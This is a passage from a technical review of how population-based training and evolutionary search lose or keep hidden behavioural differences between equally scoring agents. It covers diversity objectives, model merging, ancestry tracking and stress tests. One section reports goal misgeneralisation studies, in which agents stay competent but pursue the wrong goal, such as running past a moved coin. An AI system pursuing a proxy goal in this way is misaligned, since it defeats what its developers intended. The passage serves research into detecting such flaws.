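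An agent stays in its cell until a candidate scores higher, so, unlike under drift, it is never lost merely because it wasn't copied. But chance still matters because measured scores include luck. If 100 equally able agents arrive at a cell one after another, the occupant is replaced about four times on average, and the agent with the luckiest score ends up in the cell.

A method that combines score and novelty can also work inside PBT. Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training*, trained populations of 40 image classifiers. In some generations they took the 30 most accurate networks and kept the 20 whose errors differed most from the others'. The descriptor was a list of which of 400 validation images a network classified correctly, so two equally accurate networks counted as different if they failed on different images. In the maze example,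 the equivalent would be a list of which test mazes an agent solved. It would distinguish many equally good agents, but not an A from a B, because none of the test mazes has a locked door.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the method reached 92.8% test accuracy, compared with 91.5% for ordinary PBT and 92.4% for a single network with a hand-designed learning-rate schedule. Liang and colleagues also evolved the loss function, added crossover between hyperparameters, and trained networks on the predictions of the previous best network. They did not remove these components one at a time, so the gain from novelty is unknown.

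### Diversity objectives for policies

Training can reward policies directly for being different, instead of choosing among finished agents. Diversity via Determinants (DvD) summarises each policy by its actions in a sample of situations and builds a table of how similar each pair is, with a 1 where a policy is compared with itself. For two policies with similarity k, the table's determinant is 1 − k², which is zero when they behave identically and rises to one as they become less alike. DvD adds a reward for a large determinant to the ordinary reward.

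For larger populations, the determinant is zero if any two policies are identical. A population of ten identical As and ten identical Bs has a determinant of zero, even if the sampled situations include a locked door, where the two groups behave quite differently. The average difference between pairs would be high for this population, even though it has only two clusters. DvD instead encourages every agent to be distinct. Derek and Isola report that the determinant approach works best with populations of only three or five.

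ADAP trains one network that can produce many policies. The network receives three extra numbers that stay fixed during an episode, and different numbers give different policies. Training penalizes the network when two of its policies give each action a similar probability in the same situation.

Derek and Isola trained it in a simple world where agents live longer by collecting food, then changed the world. In one version the food was in a far corner, in another it was behind a barrier, and in a third the agents had to ration it. They kept the network's weights fixed and searched only for the best values for the three numbers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network without the diversity penalty, then continued training its weights in the changed worlds. The table gives average lifetimes in time steps.

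| Changed world | Ordinary network | After 2,000 more episodes of training | ADAP, after searching for 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | 40 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Far corner | 60 | 60 | 74 |
| Rationing | 28.5 | 55.2 | 158 |

The ADAP policies had developed different habits, such as a preference for one direction, which made little difference while food was everywhere. Some of those habits became useful when the world changed, much as cryptic variation does in biology. No one had to predict which habits would matter, but the habits had to affect actions in the situations used for training. If those situations never included a locked door, the penalty would not depend on whether policies acted differently at one. Some policies might still do so as a side effect of other differences, but nothing would ensure it.

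### Making a hidden trait part of the score

An engineer who knows about locked doors could also measure performance on them and select for it. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training* (Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues, 2023) extends PBT to two or more objectives. One agent dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The method first ranks the agents that no other agent dominates, then those dominated only by that group, and so on. Within each group, it favours agents whose results are far from those already ranked. The bottom quarter then copy from the top quarter as usual.

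Suppose 20 agents have the same maze score, ten with trait A and ten with trait B. The second objective is success at a locked door, and As do better at it, so every A dominates every B. If each round replaces the bottom five agents with copies of the top five, the number of Bs falls from ten to zero in two rounds. Measuring the trait makes it no longer neutral, which allows selection to remove B. Both variants would survive only if each were better at something, for instance if Bs scored higher in ordinary mazes.

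Dushatskiy and colleagues tested such trade-offs with 32 networks. The second objective was fairness in one set of experiments, measured by how much a classifier's average prediction differed between men and women, and accuracy on images altered by an attacker in another. The method found a better overall range of compromises than the alternatives on every task. When PBT selected only for accuracy, the networks did poorly on altered images, and when it selected only for fairness, most networks were inaccurate. Larger populations helped, especially with three objectives, because the method needs more agents to cover the possible compromises.

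### Archives in program and agent evolution

Program searches can keep more variants than PBT because a program takes up little space. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) combines ideas from MAP-Elites with separate islands of programs. Its published ablation removed evolution and repeatedly gave the language model the initial program. Results were worse, but the comparison does not measure how much of evolution's benefit came from diversity.

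Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve (2025) also uses islands and an archive. It summarises each new program's code as a list of numbers and compares this list with those of the programs it already has. If the new program is too similar to an existing one, a language model can assess whether the difference is meaningful. The search discards near-duplicates without testing them, which reduces the number of evaluations. However, a program with trait B might differ from one with trait A by a single line, and whether B enters the archive then depends on whether the language model rates that line as meaningful.

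The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, keeps an archive of earlier versions. It is more likely to select parents with high scores and few offspring, so an old version can start a new branch long after others have outscored it. Its performance on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%, and it did significantly better than a version that always modified the latest agent. This is more direct evidence that an archive helps a search. However, the evidence concerns the benchmark score, and an archive can contain both A and B without anyone knowing which agents have which.

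### Retraining on model output and adding real data

Developers also pass on traits when they train a new model on an older model's output. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) applies population genetics to this process and to model merging. It uses an exact simulation, small trained networks, and language models.

In the simulation, a model's knowledge consists of 1,000 items, each with a probability. An item could be a fact, a skill or a type of behaviour. Each generation draws a sample of n items from the parent's distribution, and the frequencies in that sample become the child's probabilities. This is the Wright-Fisher model with training examples in place of agents. If the sample misses a rare item, that item disappears, and later generations cannot recover it from the model's own output.

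Adding m samples of real data to each generation has the same effect as immigration from a large, unchanging population. If H* is the diversity of the real data, the model's diversity settles on average at

H = H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is much smaller than n, the remaining diversity is about H* × 2m/(2m + 1). Real data offsets drift here in the same way that new variation from training does. When two samples are traced backwards, one of them reaches real data at a rate of about 2m/n per generation, and the two reach a shared source at a rate of about 1/n. The remaining diversity depends on the ratio of these rates, so n cancels. One real sample per generation keeps about two thirds of the diversity and ten keep about 95%, whether n is 200 or two million.

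Rare items contribute little to this overall figure, so it can hide their loss. If an item appears in one real example in 10,000, a batch of 10,000 real examples includes it only 63% of the time, and raising that to 95% takes about 30,000 examples. Even then, the item can disappear in the next round of sampling. Choosing relevant data helps preserve rare items. When Gilestro divided the items into ten topics and used the whole budget on one, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same budget covered all topics.

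Small networks gave more qualified support. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new copy only on the previous one's output. The copies went from producing 30 kinds of digit to one within 15 generations. Adding about 10% real data preserved all 30, whereas the simulation needed about 5% to keep 95% of its diversity. The image generator lost rare kinds faster than chance alone would because it favoured common ones. Two sequence generators had the opposite bias and lost diversity more slowly, but they also produced items that were not in their training data. Gilestro claims only that these networks confirm the direction of the effect, so the evidence that the number of real samples matters, rather than their share, comes mainly from the simulation.

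The same idea could apply to agents. If an engineer replaced one of 20 PBT agents each round with a random agent from a fixed archive that was half A and half B, the population would keep roughly 78% of the archive's diversity in that trait. This assumes the newcomers score as well as the other agents, but agents saved early in training would usually rank last and disappear at the next copying step.

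### Merging and averaging

In Gilestro's simulation, training a child on the average of several parents' output distributions preserved very rare items no better than training it on one parent, even though one parent may have what another has lost. With N parents, the average is up to N times as likely to include a rare item, but the item is also N times rarer in it, so the two effects cancel. The 19th-century engineer Fleeming Jenkin raised a similar objection to Darwin, that a rare advantage would be diluted if offspring were an average of their parents. Keeping each item at its level in the parent where it was strongest preserved more items as the number of parents rose, but this requires a way to identify that parent.

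The language-model experiments compared ways to combine three specialists, each with its own small set of added weights, called an adapter. Merging averages the adapters, while routing keeps them separate and sends each question to the specialist trained for it. On easy tasks, merged models outscored the best specialist by 0.65 to 0.59 when the base model had half a billion weights, and by 0.87 to 0.81 when it had seven billion. In the smaller model, the plain average's lead was not statistically significant, but the lead of a version that dropped conflicting weight changes was. On hard tasks with the larger model, the average only matched the best specialist at 0.41, while routing scored 0.50. Routing also leaves each specialist's hidden traits intact, because it doesn't change the weights that produce them, as averaging does.

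Gilestro then followed three lineages of a 1.5-billion-weight language model for six generations. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation while practising its old ones, and all three learned the same six skills in different orders. The table shows final accuracy on the six skills, from three training runs.

| Merging policy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
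| Merge until generation 2, then stop | 0.79 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 0.27 |

Merging helped early, when lineages could gain skills from each other, but did not raise the final level. One model that learned all six skills by itself also reached 0.80. The experiment had no selection between lineages. When Gilestro added selection, average accuracy rose sooner, but the final levels changed only slightly.

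A separate simulation tested whether diversity was useful in itself. It evolved 60 agents for 80 generations on a problem with many local optima. The agents settled early on a worse solution without diversity-preserving selection, and they also got stuck without crossover. When agents scored points only for agreeing with one another, they converged on a wrong answer, as one would expect from that rule. Gilestro did not vary the mutation and selection schemes, so the sizes of these effects may differ in other searches.

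### When conflicting habits prevent a merge

Two models may be hard to merge because their weights are far apart or because they do different things in the same situation. Gilestro separated these causes with small image classifiers. When two networks had learned the same task from different starting weights, reordering and rescaling their units removed almost all the extra error from averaging the networks, but the extra error stayed at about 0.50 when they had learned conflicting labels for the same images. As the share of conflicting labels rose, the merged network's accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.03.

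Long separate training did not cause this damage when there was no conflict. Gilestro trained two networks on different classes for up to 6.4 times as long as their shared initial training. Each network forgot the other's classes and scored about 0.50 alone, but their average scored 0.955.

Language models gave similar results. Gilestro taught two specialists opposite answers to an ambiguous instruction to sort a list. Each scored between 0.23 and 0.25 under its own convention, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. The absolute loss was modest because the specialists were already weak. For specialists in unrelated tasks, longer training improved merging from 0.76 to 0.95.

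Conflicting conventions are less clearly the cause of the collapse in the six-generation experiment. Two of the six skills required incompatible answer formats, "yes/no" and "1/2". Gilestro moved this pair to the first two generations in one version and to the last two in another. Constant merging failed in both, and when the pair came last, accuracy began to collapse before either skill was introduced. The age of the adapters or the number of skills they held may explain the timing, but these increased together, so the experiment could not separate their effects.

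Traits A and B are conflicting conventions in this sense. A merged agent cannot both turn back at a locked door and keep pushing, and it may do neither well. The maze scores would not predict this problem. Across 39 pairs of language-model specialists, the accuracy lost in merging had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the share of questions on which the parents disagreed, but no detectable association with the distance between their weights. Measuring disagreement between the maze agents could predict trouble at locked doors only if the test included a locked door.

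## Tracking diversity and ancestry during a run

An engineer can check whether a population is still diverse by comparing the agents' weights or code, comparing their behavior, or tracing their ancestry. These measures can give very different results for the same population, and each misses something different.

### Weights and code

For N agents with weight lists θ₁ to θ_N, the average pairwise distance is

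D = 2/(N(N − 1)) × (sum of ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ over all pairs)

Measuring the distance between two networks' weights needs no test episodes, but the distance can be large for networks that behave identically. For example, a network with two units can compute 2 × max(0, x) + 5 × max(0, −x), using incoming weights of 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 5. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, −1, 2, 5) to (−1, 1, 5, 2) but leaves the output the same for every x. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is √26, or about 5.1, which is almost as large as the norm of either list (about 5.6).

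Matching up the units before comparing networks removes most of this problem, which mainly affects agents from different founders.

For programs, Gurkan and colleagues used a token-level Levenshtein distance alongside their counts of distinct skeletons. This distance is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one program into another, divided by program length, where tokens are names, brackets and so on. In a 40-token program, renaming a variable that occurs ten times gives a distance of 0.25 but doesn't change what the program does. Replacing "turn round" with "push" in the rule for locked doors gives a distance of only 0.025. Neither edit would change the count of distinct skeletons, so 20 programs with one skeleton could still include both trait A and trait B.

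### Behaviour

To compare behaviour, an engineer can show all the agents the same set of situations, or states, and record their actions. The disagreement between agents i and j is

d(i, j) = (states in which i and j choose different actions) / (states in the set)

averaged over all pairs. The set has to be fixed in advance, because agents that run freely meet different states. For policies that choose at random, it is better to compare the probabilities of the actions than the actions themselves. Two identical copies of an agent that turns left half the time would otherwise disagree in half of all trials.

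The other common measure is the entropy of a behaviour descriptor. If a share p_b of the agents falls into category b, the entropy in bits is

E = −(sum of p_b × log₂ p_b over all categories)

An even split between two categories gives an entropy of 1 bit, and a population that falls entirely into one category gives 0. The entropy depends on how fine the categories are. If the descriptor is an agent's average speed to six decimal places, 20 agents will probably fall into 20 categories and give the maximum of 4.3 bits, however alike they are.

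Neither measure can detect a difference that appears only in states the engineer did not sample, such as states with a locked door. Even if one sampled state in 1,000 has a locked door, the average disagreement between pairs among ten As and ten Bs that otherwise act alike is only 0.05%, because 100 of the 190 pairs differ in that one state and the rest don't differ at all. Reporting the states with the most disagreement alongside the average would make such a difference easier to notice, but the engineer would still have to choose which states to sample from outside the ordinary evaluation.

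### Ancestry

A PBT run can record its ancestry by noting, for every copy, the round, the source and the agent that the copy replaced. For 20 agents under truncation selection, this takes four entries per round. Three useful measures follow from the record:

- The number of surviving founders is the number of starting agents that still have descendants.
- The time to the last shared ancestor is the number of rounds since all current agents had a single ancestor.
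- Phylogenetic diversity is the total length of the branches in the family tree that joins the current agents.

Phylogenetic diversity is the sum of L(t) over all rounds since the last shared ancestor, where L(t) is the number of separate lineages during round t that have descendants today. Two agents whose lineages separated 30 rounds ago have a phylogenetic diversity of 60.

The number of founders can only fall, so it stops being informative once it reaches one. The time to the last shared ancestor depends only on the oldest split. If one of 20 agents separated from the rest 60 rounds ago, the time is 60 rounds, even if the other 19 are close relatives. Phylogenetic diversity takes all the branches into account.

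Ancestry is only indirect evidence about traits. Two lineages that separated 100 rounds ago may both push at locked doors because they trained on the same mazes, and two recent copies may already differ because a single round of training changed one of them.

### The three levels after a takeover

Suppose the fast-cornering agent with trait B has average luck and takes over a population of 20, with its lineage growing from 1 member to 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. The engineer measures the population after one more round of training, before any further copying. The winner's first copy is then six rounds old, and phylogenetic diversity is 2 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 20 = 62. Under drift alone, the last shared ancestor would be about 66 rounds back, and phylogenetic diversity would be roughly 260.

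Suppose also that each agent's weight vector has a length of about 100, and that each round of training moves it by 20 in a random direction. Two agents that separated t rounds ago are then about 20√(2t) apart, or 28 after one round and 69 after six. The average distance over all pairs in this family tree is about 61.

Suppose the engineer measures behavioural diversity by testing the 20 agents in 1,000 states from ordinary mazes. In 40 of these states the agent faces an obstacle, which 15 agents pass on the left and five on the right. All the agents act alike in the other 960. Of the 190 pairs of agents, 75 differ at the obstacle, so the average pair disagrees in 75/190 × 4%, or about 1.6%, of the states.

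| Measure | Value after the takeover |
|---|---|
| Average weight distance | 61 |
| Distinct lists of weights | 20 |
| Average action disagreement | 1.6% |
| Entropy of the side taken round the obstacle | 0.81 bits |
| Surviving founders | 1 |
| Rounds since the last shared ancestor | 6 |
| Phylogenetic diversity | 62 |

By weights alone, the population looks like 20 clearly different networks. Doubling the learning rate might double the distances between them without changing their ancestry. The family tree is a better guide to the locked-door response, because the average pair separated only 4.8 rounds ago. If that response changes on 1% of lineages per round, two agents picked at random differ in it about 9% of the time, compared with 41% under the earlier balance between drift and training. Nearly all the agents push at doors, but none of the figures in the table shows this.

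### Tools for recording ancestry

*Phylotrack* (Dolson, Rodriguez-Papa and Moreno, 2024) describes a general-purpose library that records exact parent-offspring relationships in simulated evolution. The simulation reports each birth and death to the library, which adds new offspring to the ancestry tree and removes branches with no living members. In a test with random selection, the library used at most 296 MiB of memory to track 100,000 agents over about 40 generations.

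Removing extinct branches saves memory, but it also removes the evidence of what the population lost. Someone who wants to know when the last agent with trait A disappeared should turn this option off and save the agents' weights at intervals, since the tree alone does not show which agents had it. Phylotrack allows only one parent per offspring, unless the user tracks each gene separately. This suits ordinary PBT, but versions that copy weights from one agent and hyperparameters from another would need two trees.

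Exact ancestry records are hard to keep when a population is spread over many processors, because lineages move between them and a crash can destroy part of the history. Hereditary stratigraphy avoids a central record by having each offspring inherit its parent's list of random markers and add a new one for its own generation. If two agents' lists are 7, 3, 9, 4 and 7, 3, 9, 2, their lineages probably separated after the third generation. They could have separated earlier, because two lineages may draw the same marker by chance. This happens once in 256 draws with one-byte markers and half the time with one-bit markers, so the comparison must consider several markers in a row.

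The markers don't affect the score, so they are neutral by construction. Changes in their frequencies still reflect selection as well as drift, because a winner's markers are copied along with its weights.

Keeping a marker for every generation would take too much space, so the method discards some, mostly older ones. In *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure*, Moreno, Rodriguez-Papa and Dolson (2024) measured the resulting loss of accuracy after 262,144 generations, using an error score that is 0 for a perfect tree and 0.75 for a random one. With 68 markers per agent, the average error was below 0.12 under every condition, though it reached 0.45 in the worst single run. With 435 markers, the average was below 0.01.

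In *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution*, Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied the method to simulations on a chip with 850,000 processors. About 191 million simple agents, each carrying only 64 one-bit markers, reproduced for 5 million generations, or 954 trillion births. The researchers rebuilt two family trees from samples of a billion agents, in 2.6 and 2.9 hours. A PBT run with 20 or 80 agents is small enough to keep an exact log of ancestry instead.

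### Ancestral diversity and search success

Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, tested whether ancestral diversity predicts how well a search will do. They ran five selection methods on five problems. Three of the methods were designed to maintain diversity, and the other two, tournament and random selection, were controls. On the main problem, which rewards exploring many paths at once, they ran each method 50 times with 500 individuals for 500,000 generations.

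The study's main ancestral measure was the average number of steps between two individuals in the family tree. It was not consistently correlated with phenotypic richness, the number of different outward types in the population, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. This can happen because close relatives can include many types, and distant relatives can be of the same type.

High diversity can help a search, but success can also reduce diversity when a good solution takes over. To account for this, Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer entropy, which here is how much past diversity helps predict the current score once the past score is known. On the exploration problem, under all three diversity-maintaining methods, ancestral diversity predicted later scores substantially better than phenotypic richness did, even tens of thousands of generations ahead.

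This result is of limited use for PBT because both measures predicted much less on the other four problems, and the clearest results came from methods that maintain diversity, which truncation selection does not. It also does not show that ancestral diversity caused the success. Among runs of the same method, those with more ancestral diversity did not consistently finish with higher scores. A correlation between the two appeared in a pilot experiment but disappeared when Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random seeds.

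A family tree can also help the search itself. *Phylogeny-informed fitness estimation* (2023) estimates scores during a run from relatives up to ten steps away in the tree. The estimates depend on relatives performing alike, which also makes ancestry informative about hidden traits.

The shape of an ancestry tree is harder to interpret without a baseline. Moreno and colleagues simulated 32,768 agents that reproduced after tournaments of one, two or four. A tournament of one picks parents at random, so it involves no selection, and larger tournaments select more strongly. The average number of steps between agents in the tree was lower with tournaments of one or four than with tournaments of two. A measure based on branch lengths in time was higher than that baseline with tournaments of one and lower with tournaments of four. An engineer who saw only a low average number of steps could not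 tell whether selection was strong or absent.

### Convergence in Digital Red Queen

After a takeover, agents share a recent ancestor, but their weights move apart. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, programs without a shared ancestor came to behave more alike while their code stayed different.

In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells and make each other crash by overwriting instructions. In one experiment, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and mutates the warriors. Each run begins with one warrior, and every round evolves a new one to do well in a battle against its predecessors. Within a round, the search uses a MAP-Elites grid that sorts warriors by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch. Reducing the grid to a single cell gave significantly worse results.

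Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones, but each evolved warrior did so against only 27.9% on average. Each was scored on its success against one opponent, and its success against the rest was mostly luck.

They then carried out 96 independent runs of many rounds, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and tested the winner of every round in duels with 317 human-written warriors. They measured three things:

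- *Generality* is the share of the 317 that a warrior beats or ties with.
- *Behaviour* is the list of its 317 duel scores.
- *Code* is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the program's text.

Average generality rose over the rounds. The variance of behaviour between runs fell, while the variance of code stayed roughly constant. The convergence in behaviour was weak. It did not appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues detected it only by combining many runs. Complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds, according to their fitted curve.

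Within each run, behaviour also changed less from round to round, partly because the design makes each new opponent a smaller share of the opposition. The convergence between runs is more surprising, and Kumar and colleagues compare it to different species evolving eyes or wings independently. They attribute it to selection acting on what a program does rather than how its code does it.

Some of the fall in variance could come from the behaviour measure itself. Two warriors in a duel divide a fixed total of points, so once most runs produce a warrior that wins easily against a given opponent, those warriors' scores can differ only slightly, even if they win in different ways. The code measure is also imperfect, because the raw text can include comments and names that have no effect. The embeddings do contain some information about function, since a simple linear model predicted generality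 from them with an R² of 0.44 to 0.46, depending on the embedding model.

In contrast, Gurkan and colleagues found that code converged in their mutation chains without any selection. They suggest that selection may sometimes mask convergence in code rather than prevent it. The two studies are hard to compare because Gurkan and colleagues counted repeated programs within a chain, while the Core War study measured the spread of embeddings between runs. All 96 Core War runs used the same language model, so a bias in its rewrites could have contributed to the similar behaviour. Repeating the runs with winners chosen at random would help separate the effect of that bias from the effect of selection.

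### Comparing a run with random copying

The same kind of control can separate drift from selection in PBT. It keeps the number and timing of copies but makes copying independent of the score. *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure* (2018) defines neutral drift as the case where the probability of each replacement does not depend on which variants the population contains.

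Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns (2011), in *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity*, built such a control for a simulated world of agents with small neural networks. They ran the world normally and recorded every birth and death. Then they ran it again from the same start, keeping the times of births and deaths but choosing at random which agents reproduced and which died. They did this for ten pairs of runs and measured the complexity of the agents' neural activity.

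Complexity rose significantly faster with selection than in the control runs for about the first 4,000 time steps, then levelled off. The controls overtook it at around step 7,000 and stayed significantly higher from about step 8,000 to the end at step 30,000, with an average of about 0.33 against 0.275. Yaeger and colleagues conclude that selection first favoured more complexity and later held it steady. Comparing only the final values would have hidden the first effect, which is a reason to track both kinds of run throughout.

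A good control for PBT shuffles the scores among the agents before every copying step and then applies the usual truncation rule. Choosing the source of each copy at random from the whole population would remove too little diversity. As calculated earlier, that removes 1.8% per round among 20 agents, while truncation removes 2.9% even when all agents are equally good. An engineer who used random copying as the control would mistake this difference for an effect of selection.

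*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a similar method for the Ecolab model. It uses a "neutral shadow" that assigns each change in population size to a randomly chosen species. Other Ecolab studies had counted a species as significant once it passed 10 individuals, but the shadow produced nearly the same distribution as the model between 10 and 50. Only species above 50 were therefore likely to have succeeded through adaptation.

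Drift and selection look the same in a single round of PBT, because truncation makes the same number of copies whether the ranking reflects skill or luck. They can be told apart over several rounds, because under selection the same lineage keeps ranking at the top. After six rounds of copying with shuffled scores, about eight of the original 20 lineages would remain on average, and two agents picked at random would have different founders 84% of the time. If one lineage has taken over the whole population by then, selection is a far more likely explanation than drift.

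Comparing the number of surviving founders with what random copying would produce takes almost no computing. A program can replay the copying steps thousands of times with shuffled rankings and no training, then count how often as few founders survive as in the original run. Testing hidden traits that change during training requires a full second run with shuffled rankings as a control. The match is still imperfect, because agents in the control improve more slowly and may pick up different behaviors.

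The full control removes only selection, so a change that occurs in it need not be drift. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* evolved rules for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to a table. The rules clustered around tables with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. When rules were selected at random instead of by score, the population of 100 had still largely moved toward such tables by generation 10. The paper calls this drift, but crossover and mutation were also changing the tables, and random changes tend to even out the 0s and 1s.

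Evidence of selection on a lineage does not show that selection favoured its hidden traits, since they may have hitchhiked with a trait that was favoured. Testing whether selection favours trait B over trait A requires repeated runs with new starting agents, half with A and half with B. If neither trait affects copying and training favours neither, one or the other would win 15 or more of 20 runs by chance only about 4% of the time.

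## Finding hidden differences between policies with equal scores

Trait A and trait B always produce the same scores in the ordinary mazes, so an engineer has to look for the difference elsewhere. Researchers have looked for such differences by changing the environment, pairing agents with unfamiliar partners, examining the networks, and training the agents further.

### Altered environments

The most direct approach is to confirm that several policies score equally and then run them in situations the evaluation left out. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) describe how to do this with any trained model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same distribution as the training data. To check for this, they retrain a model several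 times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. Then they compare the resulting models on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe a particular property.

Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points between networks. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. The best and worst of 50 such networks would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would do on the altered images.

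D'Amour and colleagues also tested whether chance could explain the differences between the networks. On the ordinary photographs, the spread was about what random errors among equally good networks would produce (p = 0.20). On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, the spread was much larger (p = 0.002).

A stress test can also expose a flaw that every policy shares, which matters as much as a hidden difference between them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation: an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In another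 experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The results were consistent across seeds.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, simplified that maze to train over 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed. Most preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem, and nearly all of them stayed competent. The network receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. The researchers suggest that some agents had learned to find the goal in the red channel and others in the green. On plain black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly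 between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between those two lines explained 56% of the variance in its choice between the gem and the red line, so the channel is probably an important cause, but not the only one.

They also measured how often an agent reaches an object by accident. An agent heading for the yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a complete preference. A locked-door test needs a similar baseline, because an agent may touch a door briefly while turning round.

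Scoring policies by a second reward can help explain why they fail in an altered environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse learns to reach cheese that is usually in the corner of its maze. All the training methods did well on levels where going to the corner and going to the cheese gave the same result. On levels that separated the two, the researchers also scored each policy by a reward for reaching the corner, which they never used in training. A policy with a low cheese score and a high corner score is competent but has the wrong goal, whereas one with two low scores may be unable to navigate the maze.

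Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger test. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, then ran each agent 100 times in each of 276 two-object environments. For each agent, they gave every object a score, like a chess rating, and assumed that the agent would choose the higher-scoring object more often. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the rest. A sample of the possible tests may therefore reveal a lot about an agent's preferences. Shape affected the choices more than colour did, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem, so a preference found in one kind of maze may not hold in another. Brown and Young used one seed for each training history, so chance could account for some of the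 differences between histories.

Even 276 environments can miss a difference that depends on something they all leave out, such as a locked door.

### Cross-play

When agents have to cooperate, an unfamiliar partner can play the part of the altered environment. In self-play, an agent works with the partner it trained with or with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it works with an agent from a separate training run. For two trained pairs in a two-player game, the cross-play score is

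XP(1, 2) = ½ × [J(first player from pair 1, second from pair 2) + J(first player from pair 2, second from pair 1)]

where J is the average score of the two players together. If cross-play scores are much lower than self-play scores, the runs have probably settled on incompatible conventions.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time and both receive the payoff in the table.

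| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In self-play, a pair that always plays action 1 scores 2, and so does a pair that always plays action 2. But a player from one pair and a player from the other score −2 together. Maze agents that meet in a corridor face the same problem if some have learned to pass on the left and others on the right.

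Averages can hide a rare convention. If 18 of 20 agents play action 1 and two play action 2, the average over all pairs of different agents is 1.24, which looks fairly good. Each of the two rare agents averages −1.79 with the other 19, so the engineer should check each agent's average separately.

In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and co-authors proposed Other-Play to prevent such conventions, and tested it on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game for each player during training. In the table, actions 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so relabeling makes a pair that always plays action 1 mismatch half the time and average zero. Action 3 still earns 1, so it becomes the best choice. Forkel and colleagues point out that the designer must know in advance which parts are interchangeable, and that Other-Play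 can still have several incompatible best solutions.

A simpler remedy is a larger training bonus for keeping action choices random. In Hanabi, a standard algorithm with this bonus achieved close to perfect cross-play between seeds and beat the specialised methods. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all seeds converge on the same policy made that policy very poor.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that its agent, trained only by self-play, did about as well with agents from other seeds as with itself, while agents trained with Other-Play did worse with other seeds. It used three seeds per method. If there are two equally likely conventions, all three seeds will learn the same one a quarter of the time, and cross-play between them won't reveal that another exists. With eight seeds, this happens less than 1% of the time.

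Separate teams also write different code for the same algorithm, which could make their agents differ more than seeds do. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training agents to play Yokai with Other-Play. They made 22 versions of the program, varying details such as the network design and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each, for 176 policies in total. After discarding 11 versions with poor self-play, they found an average cross-play score of 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. The 95% interval for the within-version score runs from 4.61 to 5.17, so a small gap is possible. The study covers only one game and one training method, but it supports the usual practice of comparing only seeds.

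Cross-play between members of one PBT population can overstate how well they cooperate with other agents. After a takeover, nearly all the agents have inherited the same convention, so they cooperate well with each other even if they would fail with agents from another run. The engineer should therefore also pair agents from separate runs. Cross-play reveals only differences that affect cooperation, so it could still miss the difference between A and B.

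### Comparing internals

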